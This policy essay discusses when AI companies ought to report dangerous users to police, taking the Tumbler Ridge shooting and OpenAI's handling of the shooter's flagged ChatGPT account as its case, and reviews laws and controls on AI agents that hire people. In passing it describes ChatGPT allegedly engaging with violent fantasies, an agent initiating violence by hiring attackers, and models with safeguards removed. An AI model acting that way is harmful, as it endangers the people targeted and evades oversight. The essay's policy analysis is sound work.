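The most important decision about a dangerous user may be whether to call the police. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

In June 2025, eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). They decided not to, and the company banned her account.

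OpenAI's rule was to contact police only about cases involving an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It had not identified credible or imminent planning in the case of a school shooting suspect in Canada, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). Imminence is a sensible test for whether to send a police car immediately, but a worse one for whether to tell the police at all, because the earliest warnings give them the most time to act and are the least likely to look imminent.

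The ban seems to have achieved little. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, notes that Van Rootselaar continued to use ChatGPT through other accounts. Unlike an account ban, a police report identifies the person, whichever chatbot they use next.

Nobody knows whether a report to police would have prevented the shooting. Police might have talked to her family and discovered that she was dangerous, or they might have found nothing they could act on. Her conversations should at least show how much evidence OpenAI's staff had in June 2025.

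OpenAI refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations with British Columbia's government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In September, the province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce information, and OpenAI challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its responses could influence someone's behaviour.

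Victims and their families had already sued OpenAI when witnesses filed 30 more suits around the start of September. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). Later that month, the province filed its own suit in California over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

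On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the conversations with only narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The court was due to release the documents on 8 December.

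Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April. That month the company said it had changed how it assesses and escalates threats of violence, how it detects banned users who return, and how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The statement, quoted in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, includes no figures and no new threshold for contacting police, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would report the same conversations today.

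### The cost of reporting more people

Deciding when to call the police is harder than it seems after a shooting, because OpenAI would have to apply any new rule to everyone who says something similar to what the shooter said, including novelists, angry teenagers and people with violent thoughts they will never act on.

Suppose that 10,000 users a year alarm a company's reviewers, and ten of them are going to attack someone. If the company reports all 10,000, and police visits prevent one in five of the attacks, the police prevent two. If it reports only the 500 most alarming users, and five of the ten attackers are among them, the police prevent one. Reporting everyone prevents one more attack, but the police have to visit about 9,500 more people who were not going to attack anyone. At ten hours per visit, the extra visits would take 95,000 hours.

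Many people would accept that use of police time to prevent another attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge. But the figures are invented, and the police might prevent more violence by spending those hours on warnings from families and schools, who know the person.

Police visits can also do harm. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. A police visit might help someone in that position or make things much worse. If users expect to be reported, some will stop confiding in chatbots, and the most determined can move to an open-weight model, where nobody would report them. A company with users around the world would also have to decide which police forces to trust, since some governments call peaceful opponents terrorists.

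US privacy law doesn't seem to have prevented OpenAI from reporting Van Rootselaar. Corley found that the company had not shown that ChatGPT falls under the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages. Even where the Act applies, it allows disclosure in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. A cautious company might still wait for an emergency before reporting, so the problem with imminence would remain.

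Companies have options between doing nothing and reporting a user to the police. They could refer a user to a crisis service, or report only users who show several warning signs, such as naming a target, having access to weapons and returning after a ban. Returning after a ban is especially useful evidence because very few innocent users will do it, though a company can only use it if it recognises the person behind the new account.

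### Laws that name terrorism or violence

In February Eby called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report users. His attorney general, Niki Sharma, was also pressing Ottawa for AI-related changes to the Criminal Code. After their party lost power, Sharma asked the incoming Conservative premier to continue both the lawsuit and the push for new laws, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). A reporting threshold would cover ordinary violence better than most AI laws do, because it wouldn't have to depend on an attacker's ideology or a large number of deaths.

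The US House of Representatives passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act by voice vote on 19 November 2025 (LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025)). Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a Senate version in June 2026, according to U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026). Both bills were still in a Senate committee in September. If neither becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress.

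The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to conduct a yearly assessment of terrorists' use of generative AI. Heath objects that it would only monitor the threat, because developers wouldn't have to test or change anything. That is true, but monitoring could still be valuable because nobody has good figures on how many people preparing attacks use chatbots, and the department is better placed than most researchers to find out.

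The bills are in the committee that Maggie Hassan is due to chair from January. One of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk (2026). Hassan wants companies to prove they have safeguards before releasing a model, and to report people who try to manipulate their models for attacks. She told NHPR that Democrats plan to combine the work of several committees into a single AI bill.

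Hassan's reporting rule might have missed Van Rootselaar's first account, which OpenAI flagged because of what she described. The rule could also catch many researchers and curious teenagers who try to defeat safeguards without intending violence. The release rule needs a pass mark, and a strict one might keep companies from releasing any capable model.

The European Union already requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Heath notes that terrorism isn't one of them. A company could probably satisfy the code without finding out whether its chatbot helps someone plan a stabbing. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and impose large fines, but companies have no specific duty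 on terrorism for it to enforce.

European laws on terrorist content mainly cover what people share online. The EU gives platforms one hour to remove such content after the authorities alert them, and the UK's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to remove it. These rules can limit AI-made propaganda, but a chatbot's private answer has usually helped the user before anyone could order its removal. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for criminal misuse but does not list terrorism as a separate risk.

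California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's category for autonomous murder and assault, part of its response to that law, comes closer than the other measures to covering an AI that hires an attacker on its own initiative. However, the law is meant for catastrophes, and hired attackers usually kill one person or nobody.

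### Controls on hiring

None of these laws was written for a website where software hires people. Five controls could make such hiring harder, but they work differently depending on whether a person or an AI initiates the violence. An instigator who uses an AI as an organiser will try to avoid any control he can switch off. If the AI initiates the violence, its owner may be willing to keep the controls on.

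**Spending limits** show the difference most clearly. A user can already limit an agent by giving it a small budget or a prepaid card. This could stop an agent with a lawful task from paying £20,000 for arson, but it wouldn't restrain a user who wanted the fire. A limit also wouldn't stop an agent from paying someone ten dollars for an errand or falsely promising money, and some of the recruits described earlier committed violence without being paid. Requiring the owner's approval before the agent first contacts or pays any new person would be safer, but tedious for someone running a delivery business.

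**Identity checks** are more useful against an instigator. Money-laundering laws already require banks and many payment companies to identify their customers. RentAHuman offers verification for workers, but the police would need to find the employer. If a marketplace linked every agent to a verified person, an instigator would have to use a false identity or someone else's account. The check wouldn't stop an initiator from misusing its owner's account, but investigators could see whose agent it was.

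**Payment rules** are better at tracing violence than preventing it. American banks generally have to report suspicious transactions only if they involve at least $5,000, but the median offer on RentAHuman was $25 and many of Russia's saboteurs received a few hundred euros. Lowering the limit to $25 would give investigators too many reports about ordinary purchases. A marketplace could do better by looking at all of an employer's payments together. Ten small payments for photographs of one person's home, office and car would be suspicious.

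**Screening listings** would help in the same way. Simple filters like Mehta and Deshkumar's would probably miss an innocent-looking errand, so RentAHuman might catch more through reports from its workers. It could give them an easy way to report a job, then have someone check all of that employer's other jobs, since closing only the reported listing might not stop the plot.

The EU's AI Act already requires companies to design AI systems so that people **know they are dealing with an AI**, unless it is obvious. However, Vadim guessed that Andon Labs' agent was an AI and didn't mind, so disclosure may put off few workers, and a criminal would tell his agent to lie. Disclosure could still help police recognise an AI's involvement in a case they would otherwise treat as ordinary violence for hire, and it might make a worker more careful about an odd request.

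Strict rules on marketplaces could also push the hiring elsewhere. Wagner and Foxtrot found recruits through messaging apps, which have no listings to screen and no company holding the payment. An AI could do the same, but it would lose the convenience of a marketplace's directory of willing workers.

### What open-weight models put out of reach

Account bans and police reports don't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. If Van Rootselaar had used such a model in June 2025, OpenAI would have had no conversations to flag.

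A developer has the best chance to reduce the risk before release, when it can still decide not to publish the model. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models.

Governments can make it harder to find AI models whose safeguards have been removed. Tech Against Terrorism wants them to track the spread of these models and treat it as a major national-security concern. Websites that host models could, for example, refuse to carry copies advertised as answering any request. This would stop some casual users, but people who already had a copy could keep sharing it, and researchers who use these models to test safety would need another way to get them.

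The United States and EU countries can also restrict exports of technology that might help terrorists. The US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but Heath knows of no publicly documented case of a government restricting an AI model because of terrorism. An export ban can keep a company from offering a model abroad, but it can't remove copies already downloaded there.

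Controls outside the AI company still work in these cases. A marketplace can check an employer's identity, a bank can trace a payment, and a shop can ask about a strange purchase, even if they don't know which AI model the person used.
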